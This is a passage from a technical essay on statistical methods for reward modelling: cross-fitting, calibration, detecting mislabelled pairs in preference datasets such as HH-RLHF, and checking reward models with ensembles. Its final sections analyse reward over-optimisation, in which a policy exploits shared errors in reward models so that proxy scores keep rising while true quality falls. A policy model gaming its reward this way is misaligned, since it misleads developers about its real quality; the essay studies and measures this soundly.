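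Ahrens and colleagues ran a more realistic simulation, in which $D$ and $Y$ share some of their noise, so an ordinary regression of $Y$ on $D$ finds an effect of about 0.5 when the true effect is zero. The usual solution is to predict $D$ from outside variables unrelated to that noise, called instruments, and use only the predicted part. The simulation had 1,000 observations and 200 instruments, six of which influenced $D$. When boosted trees, a flexible machine-learning method, made predictions for their own training data, the bias was 0.37, and none of the 95% intervals in 1,000 repetitions contained the true value. With cross-fitting, the bias was −0.02, and 95.9% of the intervals contained the true value. If the trees had memorised $D$ completely, the result would have matched the ordinary regression, so the bias without cross-fitting was about three-quarters of what complete memorisation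 would have produced.

In a second simulation, which estimated the average effect of a treatment, Ahrens and colleagues found that cross-fitting helped little without an orthogonal score, and that orthogonal scores often gave unreliable results without cross-fitting.

### The procedure in steps

For $K$ folds, the method works as follows:

1. Divide the data at random into $K$ folds of about equal size. If several data points come from one source, such as repeated observations of one person, keep them in the same fold.
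2. For each fold, train the first-stage models on all the other folds.
3. Use those models to make predictions for the fold left out.
4. Pool the out-of-fold predictions from all $K$ folds, set the average orthogonal score to zero, and solve for $\theta$.
5. Calculate the standard error from the spread of the scores, as if the first-stage functions had been known in advance.

Instead of step 4, one can solve for $\theta$ separately in each fold and average the answers, but Chernozhukov and colleagues generally prefer pooling because it is more stable. They found that four or five folds worked better than two, since each first-stage model then trains on 75% or 80% of the data instead of half. Cross-validation splits the data in the same way but uses the out-of-fold predictions only to measure a model's error. Cross-fitting uses them in the next calculation, and they can also be used to measure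 the model's error without extra training.

### A model that memorises its labels

Suppose a developer has a pool of 100,000 chatbot responses and wants to know what share of them an expert would approve. The expert has labelled 1,000 responses, drawn at random from the pool, with 1 for approval and 0 otherwise. The developer trains a model $f$ on these labels, averages its predictions over the whole pool, and then adds the average residual on the labelled responses to correct any bias:

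$$\hat\theta = \underbrace{\text{average of } f(x) \text{ over the pool}}_{\text{prediction}} + \underbrace{\text{average of } y - f(x) \text{ over labelled responses}}_{\text{correction}}.$$

The true share is 0.60, but the model predicts 0.70 on average for responses outside its training data. It has also memorised its training labels. The figures below ignore sampling error and assume that the models trained on four-fifths of the labels overestimate by as much as the one trained on all of them.

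| | Model scores its own training data | Out-of-fold scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction on the pool | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Average label, labelled responses | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Average prediction, labelled responses | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Correction | 0.00 | −0.10 |
| Corrected estimate | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The memorising model reproduces every label, so every residual is zero and the correction is zero too. A standard error calculated from those residuals would also be close to zero, so the developer would report 0.70 with great confidence. With five folds, each labelled response is scored by a model trained on the other four folds, which overrates labelled responses as much, on average, as it overrates the rest of the pool.

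This correction is an especially strong kind of orthogonal score. If the model wasn't trained on the label of the response it is scoring, its average prediction is the same on the labelled responses as on the pool. The two averages cancel, leaving the average label, however bad the model is. The expert's labels alone would also have given 0.60, but the corrected estimate is more precise if the model's out-of-fold predictions follow the labels reasonably well, because the residuals then vary less than the labels do.

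Chen, Syrgkanis and Austern (2022), in *Debiased Machine Learning without Sample-Splitting for Stable Estimators*, simulated much the same failure in the partially linear model. Their first stage predicted each value from its nearest neighbour in the training data, and a training point's nearest neighbour is itself. Without cross-fitting, all residuals were therefore zero, and the estimate was wrong by exactly 0.5 in all 1,000 simulated samples, whether a sample had 50 observations or 1,000. Two-fold cross-fitting reduced the average error to 0.017 or less. The 95% intervals still contained the true value only about 80% of the time, because nearest-neighbour predictions are very noisy and cross-fitting doesn't fix a poor first stage.

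### When the same data can serve both stages

Before cross-fitting became common, statisticians relied on the first stage being simple. They couldn't treat $\hat g$ as independent of the noise, so they bounded how closely the noise could match any function that $\hat g$ might have been. If the set of possible functions is limited enough, the noise can't match any of them closely, and own-observation bias disappears as the sample grows. The technical requirements are called Donsker conditions. Functions of one variable whose total rise and fall is at most 1 satisfy them, but Chernozhukov and colleagues point out that even a linear model violates them if the number of variables grows with the sample.

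They also give an example of what splitting gains. When researchers use the lasso to choose among many instruments, the theory without splitting requires the square of the number of relevant instruments to be much smaller than the sample size. With splitting, only the number itself has to be much smaller than the sample size. For 10,000 observations, this relaxes the requirement from far fewer than 100 relevant instruments to far fewer than 10,000.

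Chen and colleagues replaced the condition on the set of functions with one on the training algorithm. Splitting isn't needed if replacing one data point with a fresh one and retraining changes the second-stage calculation by much less than $1/\sqrt n$ on average, both at the replaced point and at new points. They also constructed a case where the change at new points is exactly of order $1/\sqrt n$ and the key step of the proof fails, so the condition can't be loosened much in general.

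Bagging, which averages many models trained on random subsamples, can meet this condition even if each model memorises its own subsample. With subsamples of size $m$, each data point appears in a fraction $m/n$ of them, so its influence on the average is of order $m/n$. This is much smaller than $1/\sqrt n$ if $m$ is much smaller than $\sqrt n$. Chen and colleagues tried this with nearest-neighbour models and subsamples of about 30 from 1,000 observations. The 95% intervals contained the true value 94.6% of the time without cross-fitting and 92.2% with it. Cross-fitting did slightly worse here because it left each model less data to learn from.

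Histogram binning, a calibration method, is a third case where cross-fitting can be skipped. It sorts a model's scores into bins with equal numbers of data points and replaces each score with the share of positive labels in its bin. The same data determines both the bin boundaries and the shares. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, call this double dipping and prove that it is harmless. The boundaries depend only on the scores. Once the boundaries are fixed, the points strictly between two of them behave like fresh, independent draws from that range, so their labels are as informative as labels from a separate sample.

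With $n$ calibration points and $B$ bins, the calibrated probability is within $\varepsilon$ of the true frequency in every bin at once, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, where

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2B/\alpha)}{2(\lfloor n/B\rfloor - 1)}}$$

and $\lfloor n/B \rfloor$ is $n/B$ rounded down. For ten bins, 2,900 points are enough for an error of at most 0.1 with 90% probability. For a weaker guarantee, which allows the error to exceed 0.1 in some bins, 1,500 points suffice, compared with about 17,500 under the earlier theory for a version that splits the data. Much of that difference comes from loose mathematics. On a dataset of credit-card defaults, the split version needed about 1,000 points in practice and the unsplit version about 500.

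*Calibration Count Reuse* (Chopra, 2026) shows that small differences in how data is reused can matter in conformal prediction. This technique outputs a set of possible labels and uses calibration data to ensure that the set contains the right one with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. Suppose a developer also adjusts each label's score by how often the label occurs in the calibration data. Each calibration example has added one to the count of its own label, but a new example hasn't. If the adjustment favours common labels, it makes calibration examples look slightly better than new ones, and the cutoff for including a label becomes too strict. In tests on images with an average of two calibration examples per label, the sets contained the right label 87–89% of the time instead of 90%. With six or 20 per label, Chopra detected no shortfall. Chopra also constructed an artificial case with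 20 labels and 200 calibration examples in which the model's top choice was always right but the sets contained it less than 1% of the time. Adjusting against common labels is provably safe.

### Platt's advice and reward models

In 1999, the computer scientist John Platt gave advice that seems to contradict Gupta and Ramdas. Platt scaling turns a classifier's scores into probabilities by fitting an S-shaped curve with two parameters, a slope and an intercept. Platt recommended fitting the curve on held-out or cross-validated scores. It isn't obvious why a two-parameter curve should need separate data when a histogram with ten or twenty bins doesn't.

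The two recommendations concern different kinds of reuse. Platt was worried about reusing the data that trained the classifier. Training a support vector machine, the classifier he worked with, pushes the scores of many difficult examples to exactly 1 or −1, so scores on training data are distributed differently from scores on new data. Gupta and Ramdas allow reuse within the calibration set, but their proof assumes the scoring model is fixed before that set is drawn, so their theorem doesn't cover calibrating a reward model on its own training pairs. In their credit-card experiment, they trained the classifier on 10,000 records, applied Platt scaling using another 5,000, and took the calibration and test data for the bins from the remaining 15,000.

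When a fine-tuned language model is followed by a temperature or a Platt curve, the calibration step can therefore meet the complexity condition, but the model generally does not. The calibration step has only one or two parameters, which define a very limited set of functions, so checking the earlier temperature on the held-out pairs used to fit it did little harm. The reward model is flexible enough to memorise its labels, so Donsker conditions cannot justify skipping cross-fitting for it.

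Stability is a more plausible reason to skip cross-fitting, but it is hard to achieve. With 10,000 preference pairs, $1/\sqrt n$ is 0.01, so changing one pair's label should change the model's prediction for that pair by much less than 0.01 on average. The reward model in the earlier temperature example was right on 95% of training pairs and 70% of new ones. By Efron's formula, that 25-point gap means an average covariance of 0.125 between label and prediction. The variance of a yes-or-no label is at most 0.25, so reversing a label would reverse the model's prediction at least half the time. This is a rough figure, because the formula strictly applies to new labels for the same pairs. Bagging would solve the problem in theory, but each reward model could train on only a few dozen of the 10,000 pairs.

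Gentler training comes closer to being stable. Chen and colleagues note that some forms of stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, are stable. A single pass with small steps gives each pair only one chance to influence the model. Another option is to freeze the language model and train only its final layer. With 4,000 weights and 400,000 pairs, the gap in log loss between training and held-out pairs is about 0.01, by the approximation from the earlier discussion of optimism. Neither approach guarantees stability, but a developer can look for problems by comparing score gaps on training pairs with those on held-out pairs. If the two distributions clearly differ, the training pairs are unsuitable for calibration.

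Cross-fitting is hardly worth the effort when the correction is a temperature. Setting aside 1,000 of 100,000 pairs removes 1% of the reward model's training data and requires no extra training run. Cross-fitting is more useful for corrections that need a reliable score for every training pair, such as deciding which labels to change.

### What cross-fitting guarantees

If the data points are independent draws from one population, the errors of each fold's model are independent of the noise in the fold it scores. Splitting provides only this independence, and accurate estimates and confidence intervals also require reasonably good first-stage models. A common benchmark is that the models' errors shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$, but Ahrens and colleagues warn that no known method achieves this for complicated functions of many variables unless the functions have some simplifying structure. In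 the MTurk example, reasonable choices of machine-learning method led to substantially different estimates. An analyst who tried several methods and reported the most appealing estimate would reintroduce circularity through that selection, even if every estimate was cross-fitted.

For the folds to be independent, related pairs also need to stay in the same fold. They can be grouped by annotator, as with the scientists' rankings earlier, or by prompt if the same prompt appears many times. Cross-fitting doesn't deal with distribution shift, because all the folds come from the same source. Landesberg and Narayan (2025) describe a method for correcting AI judges that can use cross-fitting. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, they found that a calibration learned on one model's responses overrated a deliberately unhelpful model by 0.31 on average.

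Out-of-fold scores also come from slightly different models than the one a developer releases. In five-fold cross-fitting, five reward models each train on 80% of the pairs, while the released model may train on all of them. A temperature fitted to the five models' scores suits the released model only if its scores have a similar scale. That is likely if training is stable, but a developer could check it on a small held-out set.

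### Applications to preference learning

Several recent papers apply parts of this theory to human preferences. *Fisher Random Walk* (2025) develops orthogonal estimates for comparing language models from preference data. It also uses cross-fitting in a statistic that reweights comparisons from one subject area, such as sports questions, to draw conclusions about another. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (2025) adds an auxiliary preference model to training. The resulting method is doubly robust, which means it converges on the right answer if either of two components is correct, in this case the auxiliary model or the reference policy. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) has a similar aim. Double robustness is closely related to orthogonality, so it protects against an imperfect first stage, but it does not by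 itself protect against own-observation bias.

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, combine many cheap AI labels with fewer human ones. One of their methods modifies direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model by treating the policy's own log-probabilities, relative to a reference model, as scores. Write $\ell$ for the log loss on a pair. Their corrected loss is

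$$\underbrace{\text{average } \ell(\text{AI label})}_{\text{AI-labelled pairs}} - \underbrace{\text{average } w\,\big[\ell(\text{AI label}) - \ell(\text{human label})\big]}_{\text{human-labelled pairs}}.$$

The second average estimates how much the AI labels distort the loss. The weights $w$ adjust for the two sets of responses coming from different models. When these weights have to be estimated, Xia and colleagues use sample splitting to keep them independent of the pairs they are applied to. In experiments on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue, their methods did better than simply mixing the two kinds of label.

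The splitting covers the weights but not the policy, which trains on the same human-labelled pairs that supply the correction. The bracket in the formula is zero when the two labels agree. When they disagree, it equals the policy's score gap in favour of the response the human chose, so the loss keeps falling without limit as that gap grows. A policy that could memorise those pairs could therefore reduce the loss indefinitely without learning anything general about the AI labeller's mistakes. This is an inference from the formula, and Xia and colleagues don't report that it happened. Their theoretical bounds depend on how complex the policy is allowed to be, much as Donsker conditions do. Their strongest result, for a companion method that estimates how often people would prefer one policy's responses to another's, applies only to policies fixed in advance.

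## Relabelling preference data with reward models trained on it

Cross-fitting is most useful when a correction needs a score for every training pair, as relabelling does. In January 2024, Wang and colleagues relabelled a popular preference dataset with reward models trained on the same labels. Such models may have memorised wrong labels, in which case too few labels look wrong. They may also share a bias that makes correct labels look wrong, and retraining then seems to confirm that those labels were wrong. Cross-fitting helps with memorisation but not with a shared bias.

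### Ten reward models, one set of labels

The dataset was HH-RLHF, in which Anthropic's crowd workers compared chatbot responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. Wang and colleagues pooled its pairs and split them again into 151,000 for training and 17,000 for validation, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for hh-rlhf-strength-cleaned*. They then trained ten reward models on the same training pairs, each in a different random order, and averaged the ten score gaps for every pair:

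$$s = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{m=1}^{10}\big[r_m(x,y_c) - r_m(x,y_r)\big].$$

They call $s$ the pair's preference strength. It was negative for about 25% of the training pairs, meaning that the models, on average, scored the rejected response higher than the chosen one.

Wang and colleagues tried several treatments, the simplest of which was to flip the labels of the pairs with the lowest strength. They also tried soft labels, which replace a definite choice with a probability, so a model is penalised less for disagreeing with the label. Another treatment added the strength to the loss as a margin, making the loss $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) - s)$. With $s = -2$, a model that scores the rejected response 2 points higher than the chosen one has a loss of 0.69, instead of the 2.13 it would have without the margin, so training pushes it less toward that label.

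Changing the order of the data makes the ten models differ slightly, and averaging them removes some of the resulting noise. But every model has trained on every label, so $s$ is never an out-of-fold score for a training pair.

### Agreement with GPT-4

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label validation pairs to test whether low strength indicates a wrong label. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest strength and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. For pairs with a strength near zero, agreement was 54.4%, close to chance.

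The check on the validation pairs is the best evidence in the paper. It isn't circular, because the ten models had not trained on those pairs, so an annotator's error on one of them couldn't have influenced its strength. However, the flipped labels were on training pairs, where an error could have influenced the strength, and Hugging Face lists GPT-4 labels for the validation set only. The check therefore supports using strength on pairs the models haven't seen. Cross-fitting would have made that possible for the training pairs too.

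The lowest 500 pairs are also only about 3% of the validation set, whereas Wang and colleagues flipped the lowest 10% of training pairs in their final comparison. Suppose that GPT-4's agreement with the labels rises linearly from 16.4% at the bottom of the ranking to 54.4% at zero strength, and that zero lies a quarter of the way up, as it does in the training data. Agreement in the lowest tenth would then average about 24%. If training pairs behaved like validation pairs, then by GPT-4's standard about 76% of the flips would be right and 24% would make a correct label wrong, so flipping would still improve the labels overall.

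### How memorisation hides wrong labels

In a hypothetical dataset of 1,000 training pairs, 200 have the wrong label. When models score pairs they weren't trained on, the score gap averages +1 for correctly labelled pairs and −1 for mislabelled ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. Training on a pair raises its gap, whether its label is right or wrong. The table shows what happens if a developer flips the label of every pair with a negative gap.

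| Effect of training on a pair's own gap | Wrong labels flipped | Right labels flipped | Wrong labels afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (out-of-fold) | 168 | 127 | 159 |
| +1 | 100 | 18 | 118 |
| +2 | 32 | 1 | 169 |

Memorisation hides wrong labels. The share of pairs with a negative gap falls from about 30% to 12% and then to 3%, though the true error rate stays at 20%. None of these shares is a good estimate of the error rate, and Wang and colleagues' 25% is no better an estimate of the share of HH-RLHF labels that are wrong.

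The middle row has the fewest wrong labels afterwards because an equal shift for every pair works like a stricter cutoff, which is better here. A developer with out-of-fold scores could get the same result by flipping only pairs with a gap below −1. An equal shift doesn't affect a rule that flips the lowest 10% of pairs, because the ranking stays the same. Memorisation damages that rule only if it affects some pairs more than others. For example, if a model memorises unusual conversations more thoroughly than ordinary ones, wrongly labelled pairs from unusual conversations will rise out of the lowest 10% and correctly labelled pairs will take their places.

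Wang and colleagues' ten reward models probably hadn't memorised much of their training data. A good reward model gets 68–75% of validation pairs right, so it disagrees with 25–32% of labels it has never seen. The ten models disagreed with about 25% of the labels they had trained on, and heavy memorisation would have made that figure much smaller. Wang and colleagues report training for one pass through the data, which is consistent with little memorisation, although some of their training curves run longer.

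### How a shared bias changes correct labels

A dataset might contain 1,000 correctly labelled pairs, with the longer response better in 900 and the shorter one better in 100. If all ten reward models learn only that longer is better, they all score the 100 exceptions the wrong way round. Those pairs then have the lowest strength, so the developer flips their correct labels.

Before relabelling, a model that always predicts with 90% confidence that the longer response will win has an accuracy of 90% and a log loss of 0.33. After relabelling, the longer response wins every comparison, and a retrained model that is 99% confident has an accuracy of 100% and a log loss of 0.01. Against the original, correct labels, the retrained model's accuracy is still 90%, but its log loss has risen to 0.47. Relabelling has made the model worse, even though both measures improved on the relabelled data.

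Out-of-fold scores wouldn't prevent this, because the bias comes from the other 900 pairs, and most of those are in the training folds whichever fold the developer leaves out. Agreement among ten models doesn't help either, since they learned the same rule from the same data.

The example weakens two pieces of evidence in the paper that the low-strength labels were wrong. Wang and colleagues sorted the training pairs by strength, trained a new reward model on each tenth separately, and tested it on the validation set. Training on either of the two lowest tenths lowered accuracy, the next two gave about 50%, and the others raised accuracy. Flipping the labels in the lowest groups made those pairs useful. Correct labels can produce the same pattern. If a developer trained a model on only the 100 exceptions above, it would learn that shorter is better and get 10% of validation pairs right. With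 flipped labels it would get 90%, although every original label was correct. The experiment shows that the low-strength pairs conflict with the majority, which is why they had low strength.

Wang and colleagues also observed that training loss was lower after flipping, and took this as a sign that the flipped pairs were more consistent with the rest of the data. The random-number check from brain imaging shows why this proves little. Suppose all the labels were random, and a developer flipped every pair with a negative strength. Each label would then match the ensemble's average score. A new reward model could fit these labels far more easily than the original random ones, even though they would contain no information about anyone's preferences.

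### Which mistake costs more

A missed error leaves one wrong label in the data, and if such errors are random they partly cancel out. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped 30% of the labels in four preference datasets at random and found that reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. The noise mostly moved predicted probabilities towards 50% and seldom reversed the predicted preference. These percentages somewhat understate the damage, because guessing alone scores 50%. The lowest, 79%, was for a 7-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF. If that model's best accuracy was 70%, it fell to about 55% and lost most of its advantage over guessing.

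Flips caused by a shared bias all push the model in the same direction, so they don't cancel. They also remove the examples that could have corrected the bias. Such a wrong flip is therefore likely to do more damage than a missed error. Shen and colleagues' experiment can't test this because it flipped labels at random.

### Whether GPT-4's labels favour the method

Wang and colleagues suspected that the validation labels were noisy too, so they had GPT-4 relabel the validation set and compared their final reward models on both sets of labels. On the original human labels, the uncorrected model and the one that used only margins did slightly better than the models with flipped or soft labels. On GPT-4's labels, the model with soft labels and margins did especially well.

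Random errors in the human labels can't explain this change of order. If a model's true accuracy is $a$ and a share $e$ of the labels is wrong at random, its measured accuracy will be

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e.$$

With 20% of labels wrong, a model that is right 80% of the time scores 68%, and one that is right 85% of the time scores 71%. The noise narrows the gap but doesn't reverse it. Chance might reverse a small gap, since an accuracy of about 70% on 17,000 pairs has a standard error of roughly a third of a percentage point. If chance doesn't explain a reversal, GPT-4 and the crowd workers must disagree systematically, and the best correction depends on whose preferences the reward model is supposed to predict.

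GPT-4's labels are not circular in the strict sense, because GPT-4 played no part in training the ten models, but they could still favour the method. Flipping moves the training labels towards the ten models' shared preferences. If GPT-4 has some of the same preferences, such as for longer answers, its labels will favour the change. The dataset card doesn't include the labelling prompt or report any human check of GPT-4's choices, so the size of this effect is unknown. Wang and colleagues also used the corrected reward models to train policies, which beat the baseline on harmful prompts and, less clearly, on helpful ones. Those comparisons had the advantage of using new responses, but GPT-4 was again the judge.

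### Confident learning and out-of-fold probabilities

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019), a general method for finding label errors, already required the precaution that Wang and colleagues left out, which is to get each example's predicted probabilities from a model that wasn't trained on that example. Northcutt and colleagues usually did this by four-fold cross-validation. For each class $j$, they compute a threshold $t_j$, the average probability that the model assigns to class $j$ among examples labelled $j$. An example with a different label is a likely error if its probability for class $j$ is at least $t_j$. If several classes meet their thresholds, the method uses the most probable one. Northcutt and colleagues then remove the likely errors, whereas Wang and colleagues flipped their labels.

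To apply this to preference pairs, a developer could shuffle the order of the two responses and treat "first is better" and "second is better" as the classes. Suppose the average out-of-fold confidence in the given label is 62%, which becomes the threshold. A pair is then likely mislabelled if the model gives the rejected response a 70% chance of being better. If the model has memorised its labels, the threshold might rise to 90% and the rejected response's probability might fall to 40%, so the method would miss the pair.

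Northcutt and colleagues prove that their method can find every error exactly, but they assume that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. For shuffled preference pairs, this would make every pair equally likely to have the wrong label, however close the two responses were in quality. Annotators surely make more mistakes on close pairs, so the guarantee doesn't apply to preference data.

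In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (May 2026), Pan, Yang and colleagues applied the method's software, Cleanlab, to five preference datasets. They estimated that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 48% of those in SHP, a collection of Reddit replies, were noisy. The estimates for the other three datasets were between 1% and 6%.

Pan and colleagues treated each response as a separate example with its own label, so the two high figures are not rates of wrong preferences. A rejected response may be good even if the chosen one was slightly better. The method would also give a figure near 50% if the model had learned nothing. When probabilities have no relation to the labels, each threshold is just the average probability for that class, and about half of all examples will be above average for the class they don't belong to. The 48% for SHP may mean only that the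 model could hardly predict those labels from single responses.

Pan and colleagues name the library but don't specify whether the probabilities were out-of-fold. Even cross-validation might not have been enough. In their main experiments they trained a small network on top of a frozen reward model, FsfairX, which they credit to Dong and colleagues. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) lists the data that Dong's team assembled for reward modelling, which includes all five datasets in the audit. If FsfairX was trained on that mixture and the audit used it, holding out folds for the small network wouldn't undo the frozen model's exposure to the labels. The low estimates would then be partly an effect of memorisation, and Pan and colleagues relied on them when they chose three datasets as reliable ground truth.

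This overlap is likely but unconfirmed, and it probably doesn't explain their main result. They deliberately corrupted training labels and tested a new training method against unmodified test labels. They also replaced FsfairX with general-purpose Qwen2.5 and Llama 2 models on only one dataset, where the method kept its advantage over ordinary training.

### Keeping only the pairs a model already gets right

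Liu and colleagues used a reward model's scores to filter safety data for Skywork-Reward, a family of open reward models. They started with WildGuardMix, which contains harmful and harmless prompts with responses that either comply or refuse. They made preference pairs from these, preferring refusal for harmful prompts and compliance for harmless ones. An early reward model trained on their other datasets already did well on the ordinary pairs, so they kept only the adversarial ones, whose prompts are designed to be hard to classify.

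Adding all the adversarial pairs reduced general ability more than it improved safety on an internal validation set. Liu and colleagues then kept only the adversarial pairs that "the previous version of the reward model had already classified correctly". Safety scores rose and general performance barely changed.

Memorisation was a problem only if the previous version was the model trained on all the adversarial pairs, which may have kept some wrong labels because it had memorised them. The early model hadn't trained on these pairs. In either case, the filter can't distinguish wrong labels from correct ones that the model has yet to learn, which are the most useful for training. In the example with 100 exceptions, dropping them would leave the model's preference for length as strong as flipping them did. Dropping a correct label is still less harmful than flipping it, because it removes a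 good example without adding a bad one.

The internal validation set makes this evidence stronger than a drop in training loss would be. But Liu and colleagues also used that set to decide that the first attempt had failed, so selection somewhat inflates the reported improvement. The inflation is probably small because there were only a few alternatives. Accuracy on the pairs that survived the filter would be useless as evidence, because the filter guarantees that the earlier model scores 100% on them.

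### Which claims hold up

The evidence supports Wang and colleagues' claim that preference strength can identify doubtful labels for pairs the models haven't trained on, if GPT-4 is an acceptable judge. It also supports their claim that the lowest-strength pairs conflict with the rest of the dataset. It doesn't show that those labels are wrong by human standards, or that flipping them makes a better reward model, and on the only human labels in the study, flipping made a slightly worse one.

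Anyone can test for memorisation without training a model, because Hugging Face hosts the ten models' scores for both the training and validation pairs. If a much smaller share of training pairs than validation pairs has a negative strength, the models had memorised labels. For a direct comparison, a developer could again train ten models, but divide the data into five folds and train two models for each, leaving that fold out. Every pair would then have two scores from models that had not trained on it, and the developer could see which flips change.

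Testing for a shared bias requires new human judgments. Three annotators who couldn't see the original labels could each judge 400 pairs drawn at random from the flipped pairs. At two to five dollars a comparison, this would cost $2,400 to $6,000 and measure the share of correct flips to within about five percentage points. To find out whether flipping helps, the developer would train one reward model on the original labels, one on labels flipped using in-sample scores, and one on labels flipped using out-of-fold scores, then compare all three on held-out pairs that each have several new human labels.

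## Checking a reward model with others trained on the same preferences

The ten reward models that relabelled HH-RLHF had all learned from the same labels, so they could all make the same mistake. More commonly, developers combine several such models into an ensemble, often with a penalty where the members disagree, and use the combined score to guide a policy. Or they train the policy on one reward model and score the finished policy with another. Either method can limit or expose over-optimisation, but only where the models make different mistakes.

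### Shared and individual error

A reward model's score for a response can be written as the true reward plus two errors:

$$s_m(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + b(x,y) + e_m(x,y).$$

Every model trained on the data makes the shared error $b$. The individual error $e_m$ belongs to model $m$ alone and comes from such things as its random starting weights and the order in which it saw the data. If the errors are unrelated and average zero, with standard deviations $\sigma_b$ and $\sigma_e$, the average score of $n$ models has an error of

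$$\sqrt{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_e^2/n}.$$

Suppose the shared error is 0.4 and the individual error is 0.3. One model is then typically off by 0.5, the average of three by 0.44 and the average of ten by 0.41. Adding more models never brings the error below 0.4. The developer can't see this, because the ten scores for a response differ only because of their individual errors. From their spread of 0.3, the developer would estimate that the average is accurate to within $0.3/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.095, which is less than a quarter of the real error. The 0.095 is a correct estimate of how much the average would change if the developer trained ten more models on the same data.

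Penalizing disagreement between the models has the same limitation. The penalty lowers the score of a response that one model overrates by accident, but if all ten overrate a response by 0.8, they agree and the penalty is close to zero. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for policies in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. As the number of models $n$ grows, a policy trained on their average score approaches the quality of one trained on $r^* + b$, the true reward plus the models' shared error, and the remaining difference shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. The policy approaches the ideal one only if $b$ is zero.

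They also derive a formula that covers the second use of sibling models. Suppose a developer trains a policy on reward model $r$, with a penalty of $\lambda$ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's outputs have moved from the starting model's. If the training finds the best possible policy, the improvement measured by another reward model $r'$ is

$$\mathrm{Cov}\left(r',\ \frac{e^{r/\lambda}}{E[e^{r/\lambda}]}\right),$$

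calculated over the starting model's responses. When the scores are normally distributed, this simplifies to $\mathrm{Cov}(r', r)/\lambda$. The table applies the simpler version to the errors above, with $\lambda = 1$ and a true reward that has variance 1.

| Improvement measured by | Covariance with the guide | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The guide itself | 1 + 0.16 + 0.09 | 1.25 |
| A sibling trained on the same data | 1 + 0.16 | 1.16 |
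| The true reward | 1 | 1.00 |

The guide overstates the improvement by 0.25, and checking against the sibling removes only 0.09 of that. A developer who saw the measured improvement drop from 1.25 to 1.16 would conclude that about 7% of it was spurious, when the real share is 20%.

The policy writes new responses, so none appears in both training and evaluation. The check is still circular to the extent that $b$ comes from chance mistakes in the shared labels, because those mistakes affected both the reward model that guided the policy and the score used to judge that policy. The rest of $b$ may come from the annotators' shared tastes or from the base model, the pretrained language model on which a reward model is built. That part would inflate the result even if the two reward models shared no labels.

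Real policies can do worse than the table suggests. In the normal case the true reward keeps rising as the penalty weakens, but a few badly overrated responses can change that. If the guide overrates a response by 2 points, training multiplies that response's relative probability by an extra factor of $e^{2/\lambda}$, which is about 7 when $\lambda$ is 1 and about 22,000 when $\lambda$ is 0.2.

### Experiments with a synthetic gold reward model

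Measuring over-optimisation requires some version of the true reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human annotators. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, then used its scores to evaluate the resulting policies. They held the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the training set at 90,000 examples while varying the size of the proxy.

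For best-of-N sampling, they described the gold score by the curve $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence. The curve rises to a peak at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and then falls. Both coefficients changed smoothly with the proxy's size, so they could predict the peak. When they fitted the same curve to the proxies' own scores, $\beta$ was much smaller, so those scores kept rising after the gold score had begun to fall.

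Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a gold model to test three ways of combining an ensemble's scores: taking the mean, taking the lowest score, and subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the mean. Almost any ensemble did better than a single reward model. In best-of-N sampling, with up to 12,500 responses to each prompt, the last two, more cautious methods showed no over-optimisation, but the mean did when 25% of the training labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced over-optimisation but also needed a small KL penalty to remove it.

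A penalty for disagreement can work only if the members of an ensemble disagree, so these members must have reacted differently to the wrong labels, even though they all saw the same ones. Much of the harmful error in this experiment was therefore probably individual. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024), which used three models, reports that Coste and colleagues found no benefit from a fourth or fifth. The formula for averages also predicts little benefit. With a shared error of 0.4 and an individual error of 0.3, going from three models to five lowers the total only from 0.44 to 0.42. Ahmed and colleagues saved computation by giving one reward model three output layers, and this too reduced over-optimisation compared with a single score. The three outputs share nearly all of the network, so they probably share more of their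 errors than separate models would.

A gold model lets researchers know the true reward, but it also removes some sources of shared error. Its labels contain no annotator mistakes unless the researchers add them, and a proxy that reproduced all the gold model's faults would be scored as perfect.

### Ensembles that differ in pretraining

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences and varied how much the members of an ensemble had in common. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model on the same preference data with five more seeds, giving 25 reward models per task and size.

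On ordinary validation data, the 25 reward models performed almost equally well. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, their accuracy on a Reddit summarisation task averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed far more on responses that one of them had scored highest out of many. Models from the same pretraining run as that one gave these responses higher scores than models from other runs did. When two models from different runs each selected the best of 16 summaries, they selected different ones more than half the time.

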